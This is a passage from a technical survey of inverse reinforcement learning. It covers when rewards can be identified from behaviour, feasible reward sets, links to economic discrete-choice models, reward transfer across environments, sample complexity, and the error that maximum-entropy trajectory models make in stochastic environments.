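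Behaviour in two environments can also refute the model. Suppose the expert takes Right in X 80% of the time in the original world, but 20% of the time in another world that differs only in that X comes up more often. Actions don't affect the future in either world, so under the model the choice in X depends only on the rewards there, and no reward fits both policies.

This is the usual case, as counting free parameters shows. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change behaviour, so at most nk − 1 degrees of freedom matter. Two policies have 2n(k − 1) free probabilities, which is more than nk − 1 whenever there are at least two actions. For most pairs of policies from two environments, therefore, no single reward produces both. The test assumes that the observer knows α, γ and the transition probabilities, and that the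 expert's reward did not change between environments.

Some sensible goals can be expressed by a reward in any one environment, but not by the same reward in all of them. An expert might want to always be able to return to its starting point. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward can express this goal in any one environment, for example by penalising states from which the expert cannot return. Those states differ between environments, so no single reward works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for their sets of acceptable policies.

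### The same result in economics

Economists met this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which are models of choice with hidden payoffs. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that these match the MCE model with α = 1 exactly if the hidden payoffs are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with mean 0 and scale 1. We cannot tell from data on states and actions whether someone always chooses the best action given hidden payoffs or likes randomness.

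Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, start from John Rust's 1994 result that such models are "generically not identified", meaning that choice data do not determine preferences. In Kang's restatement of their main finding for the MCE model, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] for some function V, which is the same freedom as in the inversion formula. According to *Identification of discrete choice dynamic programming models with nonparametric distribution of unobservables*, knowing the distribution of the hidden payoffs does not remove this freedom, and economic theory generally gives no guidance on what that distribution is.

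Economists usually solve this by fixing the reward of one action in each state, often at 0. This leaves n(k − 1) unknown rewards, the same as the number of free probabilities in a policy. Each policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is then produced by exactly one reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes a more general version, which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state.

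Kang calls fixing one action's reward "a normalization, not a restriction", because the model can still represent any preferences between actions. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because if the fixed reward is wrong, the others are wrong too, even though the fit stays perfect. These judgements are compatible, as the expert from the original table shows. That expert gains 1 by going Left rather than Right in X, and 3 by going Right rather than Left in Y. If the observer fixes Left at 0, Right is worth −1 in X and 3 in Y, so the expert should prefer Y. If the observer fixes Right at 0 instead, Left is worth 1 in X and −3 in Y, so the expert should prefer X. Both sets of rewards fit the original behaviour, but they imply different choices if the expert could choose between X and Y.

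### Policies that no reward produces

The inversion formula fails for actions the expert never takes, because log π(a|s) is then minus infinity. No finite reward produces such a policy in the noisy models, although finite rewards can produce policies arbitrarily close to it. With α = 1, a gap of 13.8 in action values gives the worse of two actions a probability of about one in a million. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* avoids the problem by assuming that every action has positive probability and that log π is bounded.

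In real data, an action may be missing just because it is rare. Suppose an expert in the original two-state world took Right on all 100 of its visits to X. An observer who adds one imaginary observation of each action before computing frequencies infers a reward gap of log 101, about 4.6. An observer who adds a hundredth of an observation infers about 9.2. Both can conclude from the data that the expert prefers Right, but the size of the inferred preference depends mostly on how much each observer adds. Treating Left as unavailable removes the infinite reward gap, but it treats the expert's choice not to go Left as an inability to do so.

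Experts whose choices depend on the past also fall outside these models. Suppose an expert strictly alternates between Left and Right on its visits to X. Under the optimality model, alternating can be optimal only if the two actions are tied, in which case always taking Left is optimal too. Under the noisy models, an observer who records only frequencies sees a 50:50 policy and, in the original world, concludes that the expert is indifferent. The model fits the frequencies perfectly but does not capture that the expert's next action in X is completely predictable from its previous one there.

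An expert can have good reasons to take the past into account. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that collects two kinds of reward and tries to maximize the smaller total, so its best choice depends on which kind it has less of. Risk aversion can have the same effect, since earlier gains may affect whether a gamble is worthwhile. They prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories identically, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. A Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce the curved utility functions that economists use to describe risk aversion.

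Adding the relevant history to the state fixes this. If the state includes what the expert did on its last visit to X, alternating becomes an ordinary deterministic policy. This also makes the problem larger, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

Restricting the reward rules out many more policies. Ng and Russell's early analysis used rewards that depend only on the state. In the original two-state world, such a reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either action, so the noisy models produce only the uniformly random policy. They cannot represent even the expert whose rewards are in the table. In the version where Left leads to X and Right leads to Y, they produce only policies that take Right equally often in both states, because moving to Y is worth the same from either. State-only rewards can never produce every policy, because at most n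 − 1 of their entries matter and a policy has n(k − 1) free probabilities.

Some methods accept this loss to make the reward less ambiguous. One example is adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's. Kang explains that it can separate the reward from the value of future states, as claimed, only when the reward depends on the state alone and further conditions hold.

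Other methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the time and cost of a journey. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives the gradient for fitting the weights by maximum likelihood as the expert's average feature totals minus the model's. Fitting stops when these totals match, but the model's policy may still differ from the expert's.

Suppose the observer of the original two-state world uses a single feature, which is 1 for Right and 0 for Left. With α = 1, the expert from the table takes Right 27% of the time in X and 95% in Y, or 61% overall. The fitted model gives Right a reward of 0.45 and takes it 61% of the time in both states. The feature totals match exactly, but the model predicts that the expert prefers Right in X, where it prefers Left. An observer who compares action frequencies in each state will notice the error. With a separate reward for every state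 and action, the model would have matched those frequencies whatever the expert's reasons for acting.

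## What can be inferred about the reward when both assumptions hold?

The observer cannot determine the reward uniquely even when both assumptions hold and the observer knows the expert's whole policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the correct behavioural model. An optimal expert reveals which actions are best in each state. A Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy (MCE) expert also reveals how much better those actions are than the others. This extra information is enough to rank all policies in the same environment, but not in a different one.

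### The feasible reward set

Ng and Russell described the feasible reward set (all rewards that make the observed policy optimal) with linear inequalities, for rewards that depend only on the state. Write these rewards as a vector R. Let Pₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π the matrix under the expert's deterministic policy. The policy's values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. Taking action a once and then returning to the policy is worth R + γPₐV. If no such deviation is an improvement in any state, V solves the Bellman equation and the policy is optimal. The feasible rewards are therefore those that satisfy

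(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

with one inequality for each state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these inequalities define a convex polytope once rewards have an upper and a lower limit. Any average of two feasible rewards is then also feasible.

In the original two-state world, both actions have the same transition probabilities, so every inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0 and every state-only reward is feasible. In the version where Left leads to X and Right leads to Y, an expert who always takes Right gives one informative inequality, R(Y) ≥ R(X).

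The same reasoning works for rewards that also depend on the action. The condition becomes V^π(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)] for every state and action, which is still linear in R because V^π is. Occupancy measures give another version. Since expected return is the inner product of occupancy and reward, π has the highest return exactly when

Σ (η^π(s, a) − η^π′(s, a)) R(s, a) ≥ 0 for every other policy π′.

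It is enough to check deterministic policies, because at least one of them is always optimal.

For the optimal policy of the running example, "Left in X, Right in Y", there are three deterministic alternatives. With γ = 0.9, each action the policy takes has occupancy 5. Comparing it with "always Right" gives 5R(X, Left) ≥ 5R(X, Right), and comparing it with "always Left" gives 5R(Y, Right) ≥ 5R(Y, Left). The third comparison only adds these two together. The feasible set is therefore

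R(X, Left) ≥ R(X, Right) and R(Y, Right) ≥ R(Y, Left).

If all four reward values can range over the same interval, this set contains a quarter of all possible reward functions. It includes the true reward function, but also one that gives 100 for Left in X and 0 for everything else.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a more explicit description of the feasible set, for problems with a fixed number of steps. In discounted problems, it takes the form

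R(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − A(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state, and A is 0 for actions the policy takes and any non-negative number for the others. The true reward in the example has V(X) = 19, V(Y) = 21, and penalties A of 1 for Right in X and 3 for Left in Y. With n states and k actions, a deterministic policy leaves n values of V and n(k − 1) values of A free, together as many as the reward has entries. The inversion formula for MCE policies is the same, except that α log π(a|s) replaces −A(s, a). An MCE expert's action probabilities therefore determine the values that an optimal expert's policy leaves free, except for V.

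### Why constant rewards always fit

A constant reward c gives every policy a return of c/(1 − γ), so every inequality above holds with equality. Because this is true in every environment, watching an optimal expert in more environments never rules out a constant reward.

Amin and Singh also point out that an agent with a constant reward may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent with real preferences. An algorithm that always recognised the indifferent agent would have to misjudge the one with preferences, so they require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

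Amin and Singh also do not require the learner to find the reward's scale or zero point. State rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same optimal policies in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They distinguish this harmless ambiguity from the kind that arises because one environment did not test the expert's preferences. Observing the expert in more environments can remove that second kind.

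### What each behavioural model reveals

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) identifies exactly which rewards an observer with unlimited data cannot tell apart. The reward in this paper also depends on the next state, so it has the form R(s, a, s′). Two kinds of change to such a reward leave noisy behaviour the same.

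Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state. Along a trajectory, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. All action values in a state shift by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same. The free function V in the inversion formula has the same effect.

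Next-state redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its expected value for each state and action. In the original two-state world, taking Left in X could give a reward of 1 every time, or 2 when the next state is X and 0 when it is Y. Both average 1, so the agent makes the same choices. Redistribution can also assign any reward to transitions that never happen.

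Skalse and colleagues proved that a Boltzmann-rational policy and an MCE policy each determine the reward up to these two changes. Neither change affects how policies rank by expected return in the environment where the observer watched the expert. In the running example with β = 1, the observer learns that Left beats Right by exactly 1 in X and Right beats Left by exactly 3 in Y. If the observer does not know β, they can still infer that the second difference is three times the first.

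An observer can infer much less from optimal behaviour. If the observer knows that the expert takes every optimal action with some probability, then A must be strictly positive for each action the expert never takes, but it can have any size. This is enough to plan an optimal policy in the same environment, but not to rank the other policies. Under the true reward, "always Left" has a return of 5 and "always Right" has a return of 15. Swapping the two positive rewards, so that Left in X gives a reward of 3 and Right in Y gives a reward of 1, reverses this ranking but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate show that such pairs of rewards exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

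If the expert may leave out some optimal actions, the observer cannot even be sure of planning well with a reward that fits the expert's behaviour. The zero reward fits, for example, and every policy is optimal under it.

### What trajectories hide

Trajectories show the expert's choices only in the states it visits. Under the noisy models, the expert tries every action, so with unlimited trajectories this restriction hides only the rewards of unreachable transitions.

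An optimal expert may avoid most of the environment, but its avoidance is still evidence about the reward. For example, in the world where Left leads to X and Right leads to Y, an expert who starts in Y and always takes Right never visits X. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is 3 for Right in Y and 0 for Left in Y. With γ = 0.9, staying in Y is worth 30. Going to X and staying there must not be worth more, so the reward for Left in X can be at most 3.33. By a similar calculation, the reward for Right in X can be at most 6.33. Neither reward has a lower limit. If the observer does not know the reward for Left in Y, the upper limits disappear too. The reward for Left in X could be 14, for example, if the reward for Left in Y were −100. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards in unvisited states can take any value, as long as the rewards for entering those states are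 low enough that going there is no better than what the expert does.

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) bases the feasible set on the weaker definition of optimality, which requires only the highest expected return from the start distribution. This set contains the one based on the strict definition, and the two are equal if the expert visits every state.

Lazzati and colleagues also considered an observer who has to learn the transition probabilities from recorded data. If nobody in the data ever takes Left in Y, the observer cannot learn where it leads, however much data there is, and so cannot determine the feasible set. They proposed two sets that the observer can determine. The smaller contains the rewards that are feasible under every transition model that agrees with the data, and the larger contains those that are feasible under at least one. The true reward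 in the example belongs to the smaller set, since the expert receives 3 at every step and could not get more under any transition model. If Left in X gave a reward of 10 instead, the reward would belong only to the larger set, because the expert's behaviour would be optimal if Left in Y led back to Y but not if it led to X.

### Using the reward somewhere else

Ng and Russell valued rewards because they could transfer to new circumstances. Skalse and Abate show that this transfer is not guaranteed, even with the right behavioural model and unlimited data. They measure the disagreement between two rewards in a given environment on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. If the transition probabilities change, even for one action in one state, two rewards that fit the same observed policy can disagree by any amount up to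 1 in the new environment. This holds for all three standard behavioural models.

The cause is next-state redistribution. Suppose Left in X gives a reward of 1 + c when the next state is X and 1 − c when it is Y. In the original two-state world, this averages 1 for any c. If the chance of going to X rises from 50% to 51%, the average becomes 1 + 0.02c, which is 21 for c = 1,000 and −19 for c = −1,000. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid where the agent slips, so that a move to the right lands one square to the right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 3 for landing straight to the right and 0 for the diagonals, while another gives −3 for straight right and 3 for each diagonal. Under both, a move to the right gives 1 on average. If the agent stops slipping, the move gives 3 under the first reward and −3 under the second.

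Potential shaping preserves optimal policies under any transition probabilities if the reward can depend on the next state. Cao and colleagues attribute the proof to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. But a reward that depends only on the state and action has to use the shaping term's average over next states, which depends on the old transition probabilities. This explains why the expert, who took Right in X 80% of the time under two different rewards, behaved differently under each in a new world. The second reward was 9 lower for Right in X because Right led to a valuable state. In the new world Left reaches that state just as often, but the reward for Right is still 9 lower.

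If the discount factor changes, even potential shaping can change which policy is best. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent can go from a first state to a last state directly or through a middle state. Suppose we add 90 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.9, the changes cancel. With γ = 0.8, the detour gains 90 − 80 = 10, and scaling up both numbers enough would make this gain outweigh everything else in the reward. The only exceptions are environments like the original two-state world, where actions do not affect the next state and the discount factor makes no difference to the best policy.

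These worst cases show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but an algorithm won't necessarily choose one. An algorithm biased toward simple rewards may never choose one with values of ±1,000 that cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards can avoid some of the negative results. For example, no two rewards that are each nonzero on only a single transition differ by potential shaping. But such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and it may not be possible to tell whether it does from the expert's behaviour in one environment.

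### Several environments

Watching the same expert in a second environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose an MCE expert with α = 1 takes Right 80% of the time in both states of the world where Right leads to Y, and 50% of the time in both states of the original world. Only immediate rewards affect the choice in the original world, so the 50% rate means that both actions earn the same reward in each state. In the other world, the expert's log odds of taking Right in X are log 4 = 1.386, which must come entirely from the difference in value between the next states. So 0.9(V(Y) − V(X)) = 1.386, which makes Y worth 1.54 more than X. The inversion formula then gives a reward that is 1.54 higher in Y than in X for either action.

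Cao and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that depend on the state and action. If two environments differ enough, the expert's policies in both either determine the reward up to an added constant or fit no reward. The environments can differ in their discount factors instead of their transition probabilities, provided that actions affect the future. The precise condition is that a certain system of linear equations has essentially one solution. If the environments are nearly alike, the system may still have essentially one solution, but small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

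An optimal expert reveals less in each environment, so the observer needs more environments. Amin and Singh give a procedure for state-only rewards, assuming the observer can design any environment. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the expert choose which state in each pair to stay in. Repeating this with the chosen states finds the best state, and a similar process finds the worst. In every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and the best with probability 1 − p. Adjusting p until the expert is indifferent gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The observer can test all states at once, so the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the desired precision. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about 20 environments are enough.

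Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in a 10 × 10 grid where the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies how to choose among a fixed set of environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Its method picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. With 100 random mazes, a version of the method did as well with 20 trajectories as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed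 that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding.

Another experiment in the same paper used random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 trajectories from a varied set of ten environments, the researchers measured the worst loss across 1,000 new ones. It was 0.13 for the active method, 0.20 for taking the environments in turn and 0.24 for IRL in a single environment. Copying the expert's behaviour from a single environment gave a loss of 0.20, so the reward learned in one environment transferred worse than the copied policy. The paper also proves that part of the loss in a new environment shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of trajectories. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more trajectories do not reduce it.

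### How much data the observer needs

One visit to each state is enough to learn a deterministic optimal expert's whole policy, but that policy doesn't show the size of the expert's preferences. A Boltzmann-rational expert's choices do, though estimating it takes many visits. In the running example with β = 1, after 100 visits to each state, the standard error is about 0.23 for the gap of 1 in X and 0.47 for the gap of 3 in Y.

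For optimal experts, much of the difficulty lies in estimating the transition probabilities. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer can try any action in any state and ask what the expert would do there. The goal is an estimated feasible set in which every reward lies within ε of some reward in the true set, and vice versa, with probability at least 1 − δ. For S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that any method needs a number of samples of order

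(H³SA/ε²)(log(1/δ) + S)

in the worst case, and that sampling all states and actions equally achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many samples, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many.

This result requires that small changes in the estimated transition probabilities change the feasible set only slightly. Metelli and colleagues show that this can fail if the observer restricts the reward, for example to depend only on the state. Suppose Left leads to Y half the time, Right leads to Y 51% of the time, and both otherwise lead to X. An expert who takes Right then reveals that Y is at least as good as X. An observer who estimates 49% instead of 51% would conclude the opposite. If the reward were unrestricted, a small bonus for taking Right could offset the error. A restriction that makes the reward less ambiguous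 can therefore also make it harder to estimate.

Observers usually have recorded trajectories and cannot query the expert in states of their choice. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) bounds how many trajectories the observer needs to see every state the expert visits. If the expert visits S states, and each appears in a trajectory with probability at least p, the chance of missing any of them after N trajectories is at most S(1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most δ once N reaches log(S/δ)/p. If there are 100 states and the rarest appears in 1% of trajectories, about 760 trajectories give at least a 95% chance of seeing them all.

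## Can every distribution over trajectories be produced by a policy?

A policy controls the agent's actions but not the chance events that follow them, so there are distributions over trajectories that no policy can produce. Maximum entropy IRL, a widely used method, assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. If transitions are deterministic, the maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy produces the resulting distribution. If transitions involve chance, generally no policy produces it, and the inferred reward can be wrong even with unlimited data.

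### What a policy controls

A policy π produces a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) = P(s₀) Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ).

The policy sets only the factors π(aₜ|sₜ). A distribution over trajectories can therefore come from a policy only if each next state has its true transition probability given the current state and action. In the original two-state world, for example, no policy can keep the agent in Y more than half the time on average.

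This restriction disappears if the start state is fixed and transitions are deterministic. An agent can then produce any distribution over the possible trajectories by choosing each action with its conditional probability given the history so far. This may require memory. For example, an agent that takes Left forever with probability 1/2 and Right forever otherwise has to remember which it chose.

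### Maximum entropy over routes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Many distributions over routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes, such as miles on each type of road and number of left turns. They chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would express preferences that the features do not imply. In that distribution,

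P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)),

where R(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route e (about 2.7) times as likely.

With deterministic transitions, this is the distribution that the MCE policy produces. Take a fixed start state, a finite number of steps, no discounting and α = 1. Each action leads to a single next state, so the MCE policy satisfies

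log π(aₜ|sₜ) = R(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V is the soft value. When we add this up along a trajectory, every V cancels except the first, which leaves P(τ) = exp(R(τ))/exp(V(s₀)). Gleave and Toyer prove a version with discounting, which uses a modified likelihood that gives later actions less weight.

The taxi problem met these conditions. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and each turn led to a known segment. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for a Boltzmann-rational model. Ziebart and colleagues also pointed out that the maximum entropy model makes equally good routes equally likely, while the Boltzmann-rational model favours routes with fewer branches, as in the example of the two rooms.

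### How the model treats luck as a choice

To extend the model to environments with chance events, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied by the transition probabilities:

P(τ) ∝ P(s₀) Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) × exp(R(τ)).

Unlikely events make a trajectory less probable under this distribution, but a high enough reward can outweigh any small probability, as if the agent could control chance events.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Safe pays 1. Gamble pays 4 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The three possible trajectories have these weights:

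- Safe: e¹ = 2.72
- Gamble and win: 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46
- Gamble and lose: 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.90

The model therefore gives Gamble a probability of 6.36/9.08, or 70%, and implies that Gamble wins 5.46/6.36, or 86%, of the time. No policy can produce this distribution, because Gamble wins 10% of the time however often the agent takes it. The MCE model uses Gamble's expected reward of 0.4 and Safe's reward of 1, which gives Gamble a probability of e^0.4/(e^0.4 + e), or 35%.

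In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, described the error as letting the agent choose the next state, with a penalty equal to the logarithm of that state's probability. Winning the gamble is then worth 4 + log 0.1 = 1.70, more than Safe's 1.

The 2008 paper presented the formula as an approximation. Its original version considered every way that chance events might turn out, applied the deterministic model to each and averaged the results. This was generally too hard to compute, so the paper assumed that randomness has only a "limited effect" on behaviour. The original version has a different flaw, because it describes an agent that knows how its luck will turn out before it chooses. The four versions compare as follows:

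| Model | Probability of Gamble | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential of reward only | 95% | 98% |
| With transition probabilities | 70% | 86% |
| Agent knows its luck in advance | 34% | 28% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 35% | 10% |

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives another explanation of the second row. The trajectory model is the distribution closest to the environment's dynamics among all those that match the expert's average features. Its transition probabilities therefore stay close to the true ones but can differ from them.

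The error grows as the expert becomes more reliable. If we divide all the payoffs by ten, the probability of Gamble is 48.7% under the trajectory model and 48.5% under the MCE model. If we multiply them by ten, Gamble is almost certain under the trajectory model but has a probability of about 0.25% under the MCE model.

### Inferring the wrong reward

Now suppose that an observer sees an MCE expert take Gamble 35% of the time. The observer knows that Safe pays 1 and losing pays 0, and wants to infer the jackpot x. Under the trajectory model, Gamble has probability 35% when

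0.1eˣ + 0.9 = e^0.4,

which gives x = 1.78 instead of 4. Because the model overstates how attractive a jackpot is, it needs only a small one to explain the expert's gambling.

The algorithm in the 2008 paper gives this answer. It computes action probabilities from the trajectory model, simulates them with the true transition probabilities, and compares the resulting features with the expert's. Maximising the likelihood of whole trajectories gives an even lower estimate of the jackpot, about 0.28. The expert rarely wins, and the model can account for this only by lowering the reward for winning. More data would not correct either estimate.

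The first error can't be detected in the original environment, because with the inferred jackpot of 1.78, the model's policy takes Gamble as often as the expert and earns the same average reward. But if the chance of winning rises to 50%, Gamble is worth 2 on average, twice as much as Safe. An agent planning with the inferred jackpot would value Gamble at 0.89 and choose Safe.

Large losses cause a different problem. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn from people, includes a test called RiskyPath. The agent can reach a goal by a safe route or try a shortcut, which has a 50% chance of reaching the goal sooner and a 50% chance of a reward of −100. In the trajectory model, the bad outcome has a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, so the risk reduces the shortcut's value by only log 2, or about 0.69. The model makes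 the shortcut more likely than the safe route if arriving sooner is worth more than that.

Even if arriving sooner is worth nothing, the trajectory model gives the shortcut a probability of at least a third, however large the loss. So no loss can explain an expert who takes the shortcut 1% of the time. If the observer also allows a separate reward for each action, the model can fit this expert by adding a reward of about −3.9 for taking the shortcut. But this wrongly attributes the expert's avoidance to the action itself rather than its possible outcome, so the inferred reward would still discourage the shortcut after someone made it safe.

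More generally, with a free reward for every state and action, the trajectory model can match any policy that gives every action some probability. The inversion formula becomes, without discounting,

R(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − log E[exp(V(s′))].

Policy realisability can thus hold for the action probabilities even though the model's distribution over trajectories is impossible.

### The causal-entropy correction

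Ziebart and colleagues corrected the model in 2010 by measuring the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. The causal entropy of a sequence of actions is

Σₜ H(aₜ | s₀, …, sₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁).

Ordinary conditional entropy also conditions on later states. In the gamble, the later state is a win, a loss or the safe payoff, any of which reveals the agent's choice. The conditional entropy is therefore zero, even though the agent chose at random. The causal entropy is 0.65, which is the entropy of a choice with probabilities of 35% and 65%.

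The entropy of the whole trajectory is also unsuitable, because it includes the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer show that it equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. An agent that maximises reward plus trajectory entropy therefore favours unpredictable outcomes for their own sake. In the gamble, the uncertainty about winning adds 0.33 to the value of Gamble, which raises the probability of choosing it from 35% to 43% even if the true odds of winning are fixed.

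Maximising causal entropy, while matching the expert's features and keeping the true transition probabilities, gives the MCE policy. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the action values that the trajectory model implies, which differ from those of the MCE model in one term:

- Trajectory model: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]
- MCE model: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

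The first formula overestimates the value of risky actions, because one very good outcome can dominate the average of exponentials. For Gamble it gives 1.85, while the second formula gives 0.4. Fitting the MCE model to the expert who gambles 35% of the time requires 0.1x = 0.4, so x = 4, which is the true jackpot.

Levine derives the same correction differently, by keeping the true transition probabilities fixed and finding the policy whose distribution over trajectories is closest to the trajectory model. In the gamble, this policy again takes Gamble 35% of the time.

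Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the MCE policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log loss, among predictors given only the average features, the transition probabilities, and each state as it occurs. The trajectory model has no such guarantee.

They compared the two models in a simulated pursuit game on a 4 × 4 grid. Each of three agents liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others, and its attempts to move succeeded with a probability between 20% and 100%. The agents followed a random mixture of policies that were optimal for different time horizons, so neither model described them exactly. The MCE model consistently predicted their actions better across six versions of the game.

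### Trajectory-based and action-based likelihoods

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) distinguishes two ways to fit a reward by maximum likelihood. Trajectory-based IRL assumes that the expert chooses a whole trajectory with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)). Action-based IRL assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses one action at a time.

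For the trajectory-based method, they assume that transitions are deterministic, that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the expert really follows the model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated weights after n trajectories is then at most

C √(N²(d + log(1/δ))/(κ²n) + λB²).

Here N is the largest number of possible trajectories from any start state, and B limits the size of the weights. C and κ are constants, and κ depends on the sizes of the features and weights. The analyst chooses λ, a small positive number. The error counts mainly in directions where possible trajectories have different feature totals, since other directions do not affect the expert's choice. If λ is negligible, halving the bound takes four times as many trajectories.

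This bound can be very loose, because N grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Ten choices between two actions give 1,024 trajectories. The corresponding bound for action-based IRL replaces N with the number of actions, which is 2 here. It also holds when transitions are stochastic, because it concerns only the choice of action in each state. But it bounds the error in Q⋆, so the observer still has to use the transition probabilities to work out the reward.

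Zhu and colleagues also show how to plan cautiously with the trajectory-based estimate by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. They bound that policy's loss but leave open the equivalent problem for action-based IRL.

### Where the trajectory form is still in use

The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls the problem with chance events one of the main theoretical drawbacks of maximum entropy IRL. But the trajectory form is still common, partly because it is simple and easy to approximate when the transition probabilities are unknown. Guided cost learning relies on it and estimates the sum over trajectories from samples. Gleave and Toyer note that many of the main results for adversarial IRL also require deterministic transitions.

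Recent work still uses both versions of the formula. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the exponential of the reward alone, while the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also includes transition probabilities for stochastic environments. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) assumes an expert who maximises reward plus action entropy, but uses the trajectory model's probabilities for that expert, which are correct only when transitions are deterministic. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the trajectory model handles both imperfect experts and random environments. The claim about imperfect experts is fair, but the gamble is a counterexample to the claim about random environments. By contrast, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average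 Reward* (2026), which studies large populations of interacting agents, uses causal entropy.

The trajectory form is harmless if transitions are deterministic and the model treats each start state separately. It also gives the right action probabilities if actions do not affect the next state, as in the original two-state world. Its distribution over trajectories is still wrong there, since with α = 1 it puts the agent in Y 85% of the time. The observer should therefore fit the action probabilities, not the likelihood of whole trajectories.

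If actions affect what happens next, the error depends on how much the possible outcomes differ in value. For small differences and α = 1, the trajectory model adds about half the variance of the next state's value to the value of each action. The error is small for a robot that sometimes slips on open ground. Beside a cliff, where an action has a 1% chance of causing a slip that loses 100, the MCE model lowers the action's value by 1, but the trajectory model lowers it by only 0.01.

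The exponential of total reward also causes no problem when people compare two recorded trajectories, a type of data that Zhu and colleagues also analyse. The chance events have already happened, so the model only has to describe which trajectory a person prefers, not how likely an agent was to produce it.

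## How wrong does the inferred reward become when the expert is suboptimal?

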